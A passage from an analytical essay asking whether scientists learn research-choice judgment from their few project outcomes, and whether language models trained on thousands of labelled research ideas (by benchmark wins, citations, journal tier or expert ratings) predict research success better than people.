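To choose between projects, she has to learn which kinds of ideas tend to work, and her overall success rate wouldn't help with that. For example, she might need to learn whether projects that start from a puzzling observation succeed more often than projects that extend a known result. This means comparing two uncertain rates, which usually takes more data than estimating one. The table uses the same 5 percent and 80 percent standards and assumes that she splits her projects evenly between the two kinds.

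| What she wants to find out | Projects needed |
|---|---|
| Whether her success rate is 60 percent, not 50 | 194 |
| Whether her success rate is 70 percent, not 50 | 47 |
| Whether one kind of project succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 | 776 |
| Whether one kind of project succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 40 | 46 |

In a long career, a scientist could just about learn from her own outcomes that one kind of project works twice as often as another. She couldn't detect a much smaller difference, and she would need a separate comparison for every feature of an idea that might matter.

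These standards are stricter than she needs in practice, since she has to choose something and can act on a hunch. If she tries 20 projects of each kind, and the true success rates are 60 and 50 percent, the better kind will have more successes about two times in three, fewer about one time in five, and the same number otherwise. So a few dozen outcomes can improve her choices a little, but they will also mislead her fairly often.

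### Learning why a project failed

A success or failure gives her at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. But she can learn much more from a project. If the microbiology student fails to explain why some cells survive an antibiotic, she may still find out that her method for isolating them was too slow, that the cells were rarer than she assumed, and that her question was really three questions. Each lesson applies to a different part of her next choice. If every project answered ten yes-or-no questions, thirty projects would give her three hundred answers.

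Some of those answers will be wrong, because she seldom repeats a failed project with one thing changed to check her explanation. But the reply is sound in principle, and *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a model of how it could work. The model treats each attempt at something as a bundle of parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, and gives each part a score between 0 and 1. When someone tries again, she either makes a new version of a part, with a random score, or reuses the best version from her last k attempts. If the best version scored x, the chance that she makes a new one is (1 − x)^α, so people mostly keep good parts, and a higher α makes them more likely to keep what they have.

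In the model, a person keeps improving only if k, the number of past attempts she draws on, is above a threshold of 1/α. With fewer, she loses good versions before she can build on them and soon stops improving. A very long memory adds little. If α is 0.5, the threshold is 2, and a person who considers her last three attempts improves as fast in the long run as one who remembers every failure.

She still needs to make the attempts, and each one helps less than the one before. With α at 0.5, the gap between her average score and a perfect one shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of attempts. Eight attempts halve the gap, but halving it again takes about 64 in total. If research judgment worked like this, a learner who saw 33,000 outcomes instead of 33, a thousand times as many, would reduce the gap to about a tenth.

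Yin and colleagues tested the model by looking for the patterns it predicts in 776,721 applications that 139,091 investigators submitted to the US National Institutes of Health for R01 research grants between 1985 and 2015, and in data on startups and terrorist attacks. They didn't measure how many past attempts anyone drew on, because that number, k, is a parameter of the model.

Investigators improved over a run of failures, scoring better on the next-to-last attempt than on the first. But people who eventually won a grant had failed about as many times in a row as people who gave up, and the two groups had started with similar scores. Unlike those who gave up, the eventual winners took less and less time between attempts, a difference that appeared as early as the second failure. Their scores also seemed to rise between the first and second attempts, while the others' did not, though for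 grants the rise was small enough to be chance (p = 0.09).

The number of failures didn't distinguish the people who improved from those who didn't, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more outcomes bring better judgment. A grant decision is also much easier to learn from than the result of a research project. It arrives within months, usually with reviewers' comments, and the applicant can fix the weak parts and resubmit the same idea. Someone who gets better at winning grants may only have become better at writing applications.

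### When scientists publish their best paper

If scientists kept improving as they saw more outcomes, their best papers should tend to come late. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using 2,887 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals over at least twenty years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between.

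Most of these physicists published their top paper in the first twenty years of their careers, but how many papers they wrote each year fully explains this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, the top papers came at the same ages as before. They call this the random-impact rule, and they found it in six other disciplines. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same rule for careers in the arts.

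Some physicists, however, had highly cited papers again and again. To account for this, Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is the potential of the project and varies from paper to paper, and Q is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout her career. On a logarithmic scale, p has a variance of 0.93 and Q a variance of 0.21, so about 80 percent of the variation in citations comes from differences between projects. A project one standard deviation above average gets 2.6 times as many citations as an average one, compared with 1.6 times for a scientist one standard deviation above average.

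In the model, all scientists draw p at random from the same distribution. Some may still choose projects better than others, but the model includes that skill in Q. A physicist who consistently picks better problems than her peers will get more citations per paper on average, and so a higher Q. Her Q therefore combines her judgment with her technical skill, her writing and the resources of her university. Reputation may also matter. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) proposes that people copy citations from other papers' reference lists, and do so more readily when the cited author already has many citations. This would give some scientists a large share of the hits even if talent made no difference.

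The data-volume argument depends on whether Q rises with experience. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of the publication lists of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1 percent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. This is weaker evidence for a stable Q than it sounds, because chance alone can produce large differences. With 25 papers in each half and a variance of 0.93, a physicist's later papers would need about 70 percent more citations than her earlier ones for the difference to exceed chance. The random-impact rule is stronger evidence because it pools thousands of careers. Physicists' top papers do not cluster late in their careers, as they would if physicists generally got better.

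This test could still miss three kinds of learning. The first half of a list of 50 papers includes 25, so anything a physicist learned from her first five would hardly show. The data also cover only published work, so they might not show that she had learned to avoid projects that go nowhere, which would leave her with fewer abandoned projects but not necessarily better papers. And everyone in the sample had careers of at least twenty years, which leaves out people whose early choices went badly enough to end their careers.

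*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) confirms that each scientist's top papers appear at random points in the sequence of their publications, but finds that these papers are closer together than the random-impact rule can explain. A scientist might find a rich problem and publish several good papers on it before it runs out, which would show good judgment, but not judgment that comes with age.

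### Experience and accuracy in forecasting

A more direct test of judgment than citations is to ask scientists to predict the results of experiments and see whether the experienced ones do better. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) did this in *Predicting Experimental Results*, using an experiment on motivation. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 conditions that differed in what the workers earned or were told. DellaVigna and Pope gave academic economists and psychologists the results for three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. Of the 314 academics they contacted, 208 made a full set of forecasts.

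Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited third of the academics was the most accurate. Having written a paper on the topic of a condition didn't help, and the data rule out a reduction in the average error of more than about 5 percent. Doctoral students were roughly as accurate as the academics overall, and they were better at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors in predicting the number of key presses, but they ranked the conditions about as well as the academics.

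Some people were better forecasters than others. DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy on one condition predicted accuracy on the rest, especially among the non-experts. Highly cited academics did not do best, though their colleagues expected them to. The average of all 208 forecasts beat 96 percent of the individual ones, so the results were partly predictable.

The academics spent a few minutes on this artificial task and had no stake in the answer, whereas a scientist may think about a new project for months. Rank and citations are also poor measures of how many direct outcomes someone has seen, as the earlier estimates showed.

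*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a newer study covering far more experiments, analyzed 53,298 forecasts for all 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024. Of those projects, 66 had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found.

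People who forecast repeatedly were not more accurate in general, but a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other forecasters. If practice alone improved judgment, the repeat forecasters outside the panel should have improved too. The panel's members may have learned more because they tried harder, or they may have been better from the start.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioral scientists' predictions were no better than those of simple rules and often worse, because the scientists overestimated how well interventions work and how often published findings replicate. Reading mostly published successes would lead to these overestimates, though that is only one possible cause.

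Some evidence suggests that expertise in a subject does improve forecasts. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2024) reports two tournaments, with 86 and 120 teams, in which social scientists predicted trends such as political polarization and life satisfaction. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or a sample of 802 members of the public, but teams with scientific expertise in the subject they were predicting were more accurate. The lead researchers, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, say that publishing on the topic helped but feeling confident about it did not. This conflicts with DellaVigna and Pope's result on publishing. Perhaps knowing how polarization has changed over the past decade helps more in predicting it than having written a paper on motivation helps in predicting key presses.

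All of these studies are about social science, and no participants were asked to predict the results of their own projects. The studies are still evidence against the assumption that people with longer careers or more publications must have better judgment.

### The conditions for skilled intuition

Experience clearly produces expert judgment in some jobs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both spent years studying such judgment and held opposing views of it. Kahneman had documented the errors of confident professionals, and Klein the successes of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they worked out together when intuition can be trusted and found that they mostly agreed.

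"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" gives two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. They were responding to real cues, though they couldn't at first say what the cues were, and each nurse had seen many sick babies and soon learned which ones had been infected. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but it doesn't help because there are no reliable public cues to a share's future price.

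Choosing projects meets these conditions poorly, and the clearest problem is practice. Chess masters learn to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over a decade of serious play, while the academic has 33 outcomes to learn from. Not every skill needs so many examples, though. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either. Feedback on a project also takes months or years, and a negative result may mean that the idea was wrong, that someone made a mistake, or that the effect was too small for the experiment to detect.

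It is harder to say whether the cues are valid. The large role of p in Sinatra's model suggests that even good scientists can't tell in advance which of their papers will do well. But p includes everything that varies across a scientist's projects, and someone who knows what to look for may be able to predict some of it.

The feedback can also be misleading, which is worse than having none. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if a lab head gives her favorite idea to her best student, along with most of the money, it will probably work out better than the other ideas and seem to confirm her opinion of it.

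Expertise also tends to be uneven. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professionals who develop expertise, and clinical psychologists and stockbrokers among those who don't. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists, because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. A scientist's judgment is probably uneven in the same way, since she gets far more practice at tactical choices than at choosing problems. If the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story feels as sure about which problem deserves the next five years as he does about an intern's experiments, his confidence about the problem is no evidence that he is right.

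Scientists can get around the shortage of practice by thinking through cases they haven't experienced. Kahneman and Klein think that experienced fire commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought, through years of thinking and talking about firefighting. Scientists do much the same when they argue over a colleague's plan. Kahneman and Klein also recommend Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why.

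Statistical methods can do better than people when conditions for learning are poor. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula or another mechanical method. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies and about equal in 65, and the professionals were better in only 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to weak cues, which people overlook or apply inconsistently. An algorithm can find these cues in a large set of similar cases and use them the same way every time, so its predictions, though still often wrong, are wrong less often than people's.

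### Little learning, or early learning

This evidence may mean that scientists learn little about choosing projects from their own past ones. Alternatively, they may learn early and then take on harder problems, which would keep their hit rates flat even though their judgment had improved. A new lab head might succeed with half of her projects. Ten years later she could succeed with 80 percent of projects like those, but she no longer finds them interesting, so she picks harder ones and again succeeds with half.

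Professors seem to take more risks once they have tenure, which makes their jobs permanent. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 faculty members at American universities from five years before tenure to five years after. After tenure, their research became more novel, and about two thirds of them started work on at least one new topic. But a smaller share of their papers became hits, defined as the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year. Their most-cited papers tended to come before tenure, contrary to the random-impact rule, although the rule held for comparison groups of researchers who weren't specifically on the tenure track.

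A falling hit rate doesn't have to mean worse judgment. But the timing suggests that these professors were responding to job security more than to anything they had learned. Tripodi and colleagues compared people who got tenure at different career ages and found that the break followed the year of tenure. The number of hits fell as well as the share. If better judgment had led the professors to take bigger but well-chosen risks, we might expect more great successes along with more failures. Novel work may take longer to be recognized, though, which could hide some of those successes.

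The same difficulty applies to the physicists in Sinatra's study. A harder problem is worth choosing because the answer matters more, so the resulting papers should get more citations. If the physicists moved on to harder problems as their judgment improved, their most-cited papers should have come later in their careers, unless citations are a poor measure of what they were aiming for. Harder problems could easily explain a flat success rate, but they don't explain flat citations nearly as well.

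Most of the learning may still happen early. That would fit the forecasting results, in which doctoral students did as well as professors. The citation data provide little information about anyone's first few papers. Shanteau's list suggests that physicists and mathematicians do become experts at something. But a typical doctoral graduate has seen only about two direct outcomes. If her judgment is already close to its peak, she must have learned most of it from courses, papers, her supervisor and the hundreds of small experiments inside her projects.

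**If scientists learn little from their outcomes**, the first premise of the data-volume argument, that people learn research judgment from outcomes, is largely false. The argument's conclusion could still be true, since unskilled human judgment should be easier to beat. How much better an AI system could do depends on why scientists learn so little. If some cues do predict success but 33 outcomes are too few to find them, a system with thousands of outcomes has a real advantage. If success is mostly unpredictable when scientists choose their projects, the same system will do slightly better than people and then stop improving.

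If scientists learn early, the premise is true only in a weaker form, in which direct outcomes are a small part of what teaches them. The number 33 then matters much less, because a person who reaches good judgment after two projects of her own is either learning a great deal from each or learning mainly from something else. AI systems could still catch up, since they can read the papers too.

The evidence fits somewhat better with the idea that scientists learn judgment early in their careers, though none of these studies followed scientists from their first project onward and recorded what they expected from each one. It fits worst with the idea that their judgment keeps improving with every project for thirty years, which is the case where the number of outcomes would matter most.

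## What AI systems have learned from larger sets of outcomes

Several research groups have tested whether AI can find cues that a scientist who has seen 33 outcomes would miss. They trained language models on past research ideas, then asked the models about ideas they hadn't seen. Training usually helped a great deal, and in two studies the trained models did better than experienced researchers on the same test.

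A model learns different things depending on how its training examples are labeled. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, each invent a method for summarizing long documents with language models. Ana's method scores higher on four of five benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods). Ben's is much simpler to use, so other researchers adopt it and cite his paper ten times as often. Ana's paper appears in the more prestigious journal, but three experts who read both plans before the work began preferred Ben's. A model would learn that Ana had the better idea if it were trained on benchmark results or journals, but that Ben did if it were trained on citations or expert opinion.

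| Label | Does it record whether the idea worked? | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Yes, on those benchmarks | Computing power, and how carefully someone tuned each method |
| Citations | No | The popularity of the topic, the authors' reputations, the journal |
| Prestige of the journal | No | The writing, the results, the reviewers' tastes |
| Scientists' opinions | No | The raters' own interests and favorite methods |

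The last three labels still carry some information about success, since people seldom build on a method that doesn't work. But a model that predicts them well may mainly have learned what scientists like.

### Which of two ideas worked

Wen and colleagues took their idea pairs from papers at major AI conferences. Each pair comes with a goal, such as getting a language model to break its safety rules, and a label showing which idea did better on more benchmarks. They left out ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. They then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a search agent that finds and summarizes related papers. In every test pair, at least one idea dated from after June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, so the model couldn't just remember the result.

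The system was right on 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs. GPT-4.1 with the same search agent but no fine-tuning scored 52 percent, which Wen and his co-authors describe as no better than guessing.

That description may be too harsh because of how they scored the answers. They asked the model about each pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the winner both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random would score 25 percent, and one that always picks the first idea would score zero. If the untrained model changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, it must have been right on 65 percent of the rest to reach 52 percent overall. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more consistent answers. For the same reason, 77 percent may understate how often the trained system picks the winner when asked once.

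To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each had written between 2 and 90 papers. The average was 18.6, which corresponds to about 17 direct outcomes under the formula and inputs used earlier for machine learning researchers. Five researchers judged the pairs on each of five topics, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 percent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent).

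With only 45 pairs, luck could explain this gap. If the system and the majority vote were equally good and made unrelated errors, one would still beat the other by seven pairs or more about one time in six.

The experts' low score is harder to explain away. They agreed with their own group's majority 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69 percent of the time. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raises the human score to 60 percent (27 pairs), which Wen and his co-authors treat as a ceiling on what people can do. But if five people tossed coins on nine pairs, the best of them would average about 69 percent. The experts seem to have shared some opinions about which ideas were promising, and those opinions didn't help them.

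The 45 pairs were unusually hard, though. The system scored 13 points lower on them than on the full test, and the experts didn't judge the other 1,540 pairs. A researcher choosing her own next project would also spend more than nine minutes deciding.

The main weakness of the study is that nearly all of its pairs come from published papers. Authors usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so a model could do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost. They also had a language model suggest other features the system might rely on, such as how specialized an idea is, and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81 percent when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69 percent when the losing idea did. The system relies on some of these features, but they can't explain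 most of its accuracy.

A smaller test avoids the problem of published successes. In an earlier study, researchers had carried out 35 new ideas, about half of them from an AI system, and spent an average of 103 hours on each. None of the ideas or results had appeared online. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method, dropped the ties and asked their system which had done better. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. This test is the closest to a scientist's real choice because it includes ideas that failed, but it also has the least data.

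In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also used benchmark results as labels. They collected 11,488 pairs from leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by their scores on one benchmark. After training on most of these, a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 77.1 percent on 869 other pairs. GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 61.1 percent. The study mainly compares AI models with each other, so we can't tell from it how well people would do.

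The number of pairs makes the training set look larger than it is. Ten methods on a leaderboard can form 45 pairs but supply only ten results. The training pairs came from at most 2,893 ideas.

Leaderboard results are also harder to interpret because the methods come from different papers. One method may rank higher because its authors could afford a bigger model. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ideas only within a paper. Mule and colleagues tested their models on ideas from the same years as the training ideas, so the models could draw on later findings that a scientist choosing a project wouldn't have.

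The models did worse on unfamiliar material. On 705 pairs from outside natural language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best model scored 49 percent and GPT-5 scored 46 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent under the scoring rule used. On a version of Wen's test set, the best model scored 67.5 percent. Mule and her co-authors compare this with 51 percent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version had reached 77 percent on nearly the same pairs.

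### Which papers scientists cite, and where they appear

Citation counts exist for millions of papers in every field, so training sets can be much larger. Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, and 83 percent of the pairs are from physics. Given the titles and abstracts of two papers, the model predicts which has more citations. In one example, it correctly chose a paper on a general training algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer.

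The best model, Qwen3-30B, scored 69.7 percent before this training and 82.7 percent after it on 1,000 pairs of papers it hadn't seen. It did just as well on 904 pairs from 2025, later than any of the training data. The training also improved its predictions of other measures of approval. On pairs of conference submissions, it picked the one with the higher review scores 88.5 percent of the time, up from about 77 percent.

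Some of these results are weaker evidence for the value of the training data than they seem. Without the training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent, only 11 pairs out of 1,000 fewer than the trained model, and it did better than the trained model in computer science. It may have seen some of the papers before, since the main test includes papers from before 2025. The test pairs are also easier than the training pairs. A paper with 26 citations and one with 18 could form a training pair, but in a test pair the gap had to be at least 32 citations and at least half of the higher count, as with 64 and 32. The main comparisons are again with other AI models.

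Tong and colleagues tested whether the model just recognizes famous authors or fashionable topics. When they compared papers linked to the same professor, or papers on closely matched topics, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. This makes it more likely that the model has learned something about the papers themselves. Still, a paper can attract citations because it offers a convenient dataset or a good review of the field, or because it contains an error that others want to correct.

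They then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. Three leading AI models chose its proposals over the ones it wrote before training about 80 percent of the time. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so this shows only that the model learned to write proposals that other AI models prefer.

Gong and colleagues object to using citations as the label because they build up over years and depend on the journal and the authors' connections, none of which a reviewer knows when judging an idea. They used the journal instead. For each of eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers of prestige, had an AI system reduce each article to a short pitch with its research question and theory, and trained models to predict the tier from the pitch.

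Accuracy on new pitches ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models were more accurate when they were more confident, averaging 95 percent on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about.

In management, the study also tested people:

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on 4,479 pitches | 59.2% of 120 |
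| Majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members | 41.6% of 89 |
| Majority vote of 174 doctoral students and postdocs | 40.8% of 103 |
| Average of 11 leading AI models without this training | 31.1% of 120 |

The majority votes leave out ties. Each editor rated only eight pitches, so a pitch typically got about three editors' votes. More votes might not have helped, since the junior researchers cast about 21 per pitch and did no better. Neither career stage, confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted who would be accurate, much as in the forecasting studies described earlier.

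The advantage of training looks much smaller in a different version of the test. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches at once and asked which was from the higher tier, a trained GPT-4.1 was right on 84 percent of 300 pairs. The same model had scored 76 percent before training, and GPT-5.2 scored 79 percent without any. These models could already rank ideas fairly well, and they failed the four-tier test largely because they misplaced the lines between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier.

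The editors may have had the same trouble, since they agreed moderately about which pitches were better than others but hardly at all about which tier each belonged in. An editor who ranks every pitch correctly but is stricter than her field could still get most of the tiers wrong. The trained model's lead over the editors might shrink or disappear if they were compared on pairs of pitches, but only AI models were tested that way.

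The label is also narrower than "journal decisions" suggests, because it records only where each article was published. An article in a low-tier journal may have been rejected by three better ones or never submitted to them. The study excludes ideas that were never published. The pitches come from finished articles, whose authors could adjust their question and theory after seeing the results.

A model might also learn which subjects and phrases are typical of each journal, since the management pitches came from only 19 journals. Gong and his co-authors argue against this explanation because the models were near chance before training, but a model would pick up such cues during training. When they cut each pitch to a brief statement of the idea, GPT-4.1 fell only from 55 to 49 percent. A smaller model fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, so it evidently depended heavily on the wording.

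### What other scientists think of an idea

When no result exists, researchers can ask experts what they think. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose hypotheses based on the problems in recent preprints, then asked the scientists who wrote each preprint to rate the hypotheses. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility and the probability that the hypothesis is true.

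Existing AI judges did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. After training on the ratings, a model with 14 billion parameters was right 62 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the field and the question. Bao and colleagues took their human standard from conference reviews, where two reviewers agreed 61 percent of the time on which of two submissions was better. The trained model scored higher than this, but on a different task. It predicted how one scientist would rate two short hypotheses about her own work, while the reviewers compared whole papers.

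The ratings are also opinions about untested ideas. Scientists rated a hypothesis as more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt it, if it resembled their own. A model trained on these ratings could learn that preference and score well without being able to tell which hypotheses are true.

Other studies have tested models on scientists' opinions without this kind of training. In *TASTE*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored, with high confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and each pair is labeled with that researcher's preference.

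Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. On the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had independently scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. For the other 42, Baig and colleagues drew one outside score at random for each proposal and checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score.

These figures describe clear cases. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. The raters had between six months and four years of experience in the field, so few of them can have seen many outcomes there first-hand. Their agreement must come mostly from shared reading, training and discussion.

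The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 percent, with a margin of error of about ten points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other kinds of tests, scored close to chance. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both figures come from the same setup, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. On those 18 pairs, the models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to.

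The low scores show that a model can be very capable in general without sharing the preferences of people in the field. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores don't measure how well models predict which safety research will succeed. Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. Models given these examples often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

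Researchers also show their preferences when they recommend future work. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, paired future directions recommended in 19 recent machine learning papers with plausible ones from similar papers. Eight models saw 80 pairs in both orders, and each chose the paper's own direction both times for between 45.0 and 67.5 percent of the pairs. Ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, chose it in 61.1 percent of their answers on a subset of 23 pairs. Random guessing would score 25 percent on the models' test and 50 percent on the people's, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

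Trehan and Chopra don't claim that the authors were right. Researchers may recommend what suits their skills or what they have already started, and the borrowed direction could be better. Picking the direction whose wording is closest to the rest of the paper would match the authors on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80 percent, more than any of the models did. A high score on this test would therefore be weak evidence of good judgment.

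Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that takes some account of outcomes. It uses 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude, the company's AI model, took a detour that set the investigation back. Various Claude models read the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

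As Anthropic points out, the comparison between models and people is unfair because it covers only moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently makes a poor choice one time in five. Among the moments when the researcher chose poorly, the model will have chosen well four times out of five. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments. But nobody tried the models' suggestions, and the judge might favor the kind of step a Claude model would propose. These are also tactical choices within a project, and people get plenty of feedback on those too.

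### How much the amount of data mattered

If the data-volume argument is right, a model's judgment should improve as it sees more examples. In the most direct evidence, Tong and colleagues report that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data, so going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. By the end of training, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models had improved from 58.1 to 77.3 percent, and the larger one from 69.7 to 82.7. The curves appear to follow each model through a single training run, so they can't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. They must also flatten at some point, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent and a paper's citations probably depend partly on luck.

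The same study offers another comparison. Some models trained only on computer science papers, which make up about a tenth of the main dataset, and then took the test in every field:

| Model | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 81.5% |

Adding hundreds of thousands of pairs, most of them from physics, to the computer science training data helped both Qwen3 models, including in physics and mathematics, but made almost no difference to the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Model size mattered more consistently. When the Qwen2.5 models were trained on all fields, accuracy rose from 61.9 percent for the smallest to 81.5 percent for the largest.

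What a model already knows can matter even more. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same 6,000 pairs, while GPT-4.1 gained 25 points. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and had read more recent AI research. If they are right, much of the system's skill came from its general training, and the 6,000 labels mostly taught it to apply what it had already read.

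Old examples are also less useful than new ones. Gong and colleagues trained a model on 3,368 management pitches from 2015 to 2020, and it scored 46.7 percent on the recent test. The same model scored 58.3 percent when trained on 4,479 newer pitches. Having fewer examples may explain part of the gap. But the model trained on older pitches also rated about 50 percent too many pitches as exceptional, probably because the best journals have become harder to publish in since then.

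Several of the models predicted outcomes more accurately when trained on labels alone than when trained to reason. GPT-4.1 scored 77 percent after learning only which idea won, but 48 percent after Wen and colleagues also trained it on its own explanations. In management, a model trained to reason before answering reached 40 percent, while models trained directly on the tiers reached 55 to 59 percent. Tong's models learned to give reasons and still did well, so training a model to reason doesn't always lower accuracy. But even an accurate model can give bad explanations. One of the models that Mule and colleagues trained to give reasons was right 71 percent of the time, yet it sometimes justified a choice on the grounds that the idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

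## Whether more outcomes are enough

By the higher of the two estimates above, an academic sees 40 direct outcomes in a career. The 6,000 idea pairs with benchmark labels are 150 times as many, and the roughly 700,000 citation pairs are 17,500 times as many. How much these ratios matter depends on how much a model learns from each pair.

### What one example has to be worth

Suppose one pair provides a fraction w of what can be learned from one project. Then n pairs are equivalent to n × w projects, and the AI system has more to learn from than a scientist does only if n × w is greater than 40. With 6,000 pairs, w must be above 1/150, and with 700,000 it must be above 1/17,500. This calculation overstates the value of large training sets because it counts every pair as a new lesson, when many pairs repeat the same one.

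We can guess at w by counting answers to yes-or-no questions, as before. If a project gives ten answers and a label gives one, then w is 1/10, and the model gets 6,000 answers from the smaller training set while the academic gets 400 in her career. She would need 150 answers from every project to match the smaller set, and 17,500 from every project, or about 48 a day for a year, to match the larger one.

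But this treats every label as correct. Suppose the paper with more citations contains the better idea only 60 percent of the time. The information in a label that is right with probability q is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, which is about 0.03 when q is 0.6. At that rate 6,000 labels carry about 170 bits, fewer than the academic's 400 answers, while 700,000 carry about 20,000. Benchmark labels are probably more reliable than this, at least about which idea did better on those benchmarks, and some of the academic's answers are wrong too. Still, with noisy labels, a training set 150 times the size of a career may contain less information than the career does.

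More data also averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If scientists cite papers on fashionable topics regardless of the papers' merit, a model trained on ten times as many citations will only get better at predicting which topics are fashionable.

### Diminishing returns

Learners usually gain less from each additional example. A common description is a power law, in which error is proportional to N^−b, where N is the number of examples and b sets how fast the error falls. Nobody seems to have measured b for research judgment, so the values below are assumptions.

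| Amount of data, compared with a person's | Reduction in error if b = 0.1 | Reduction in error if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (6,000 pairs, each worth 1/15 of a project) | 21% | 50% |
| 150 times (6,000 pairs, each worth a whole project) | 39% | 78% |
| 17,500 times (700,000 pairs, each worth a whole project) | 62% | 95% |

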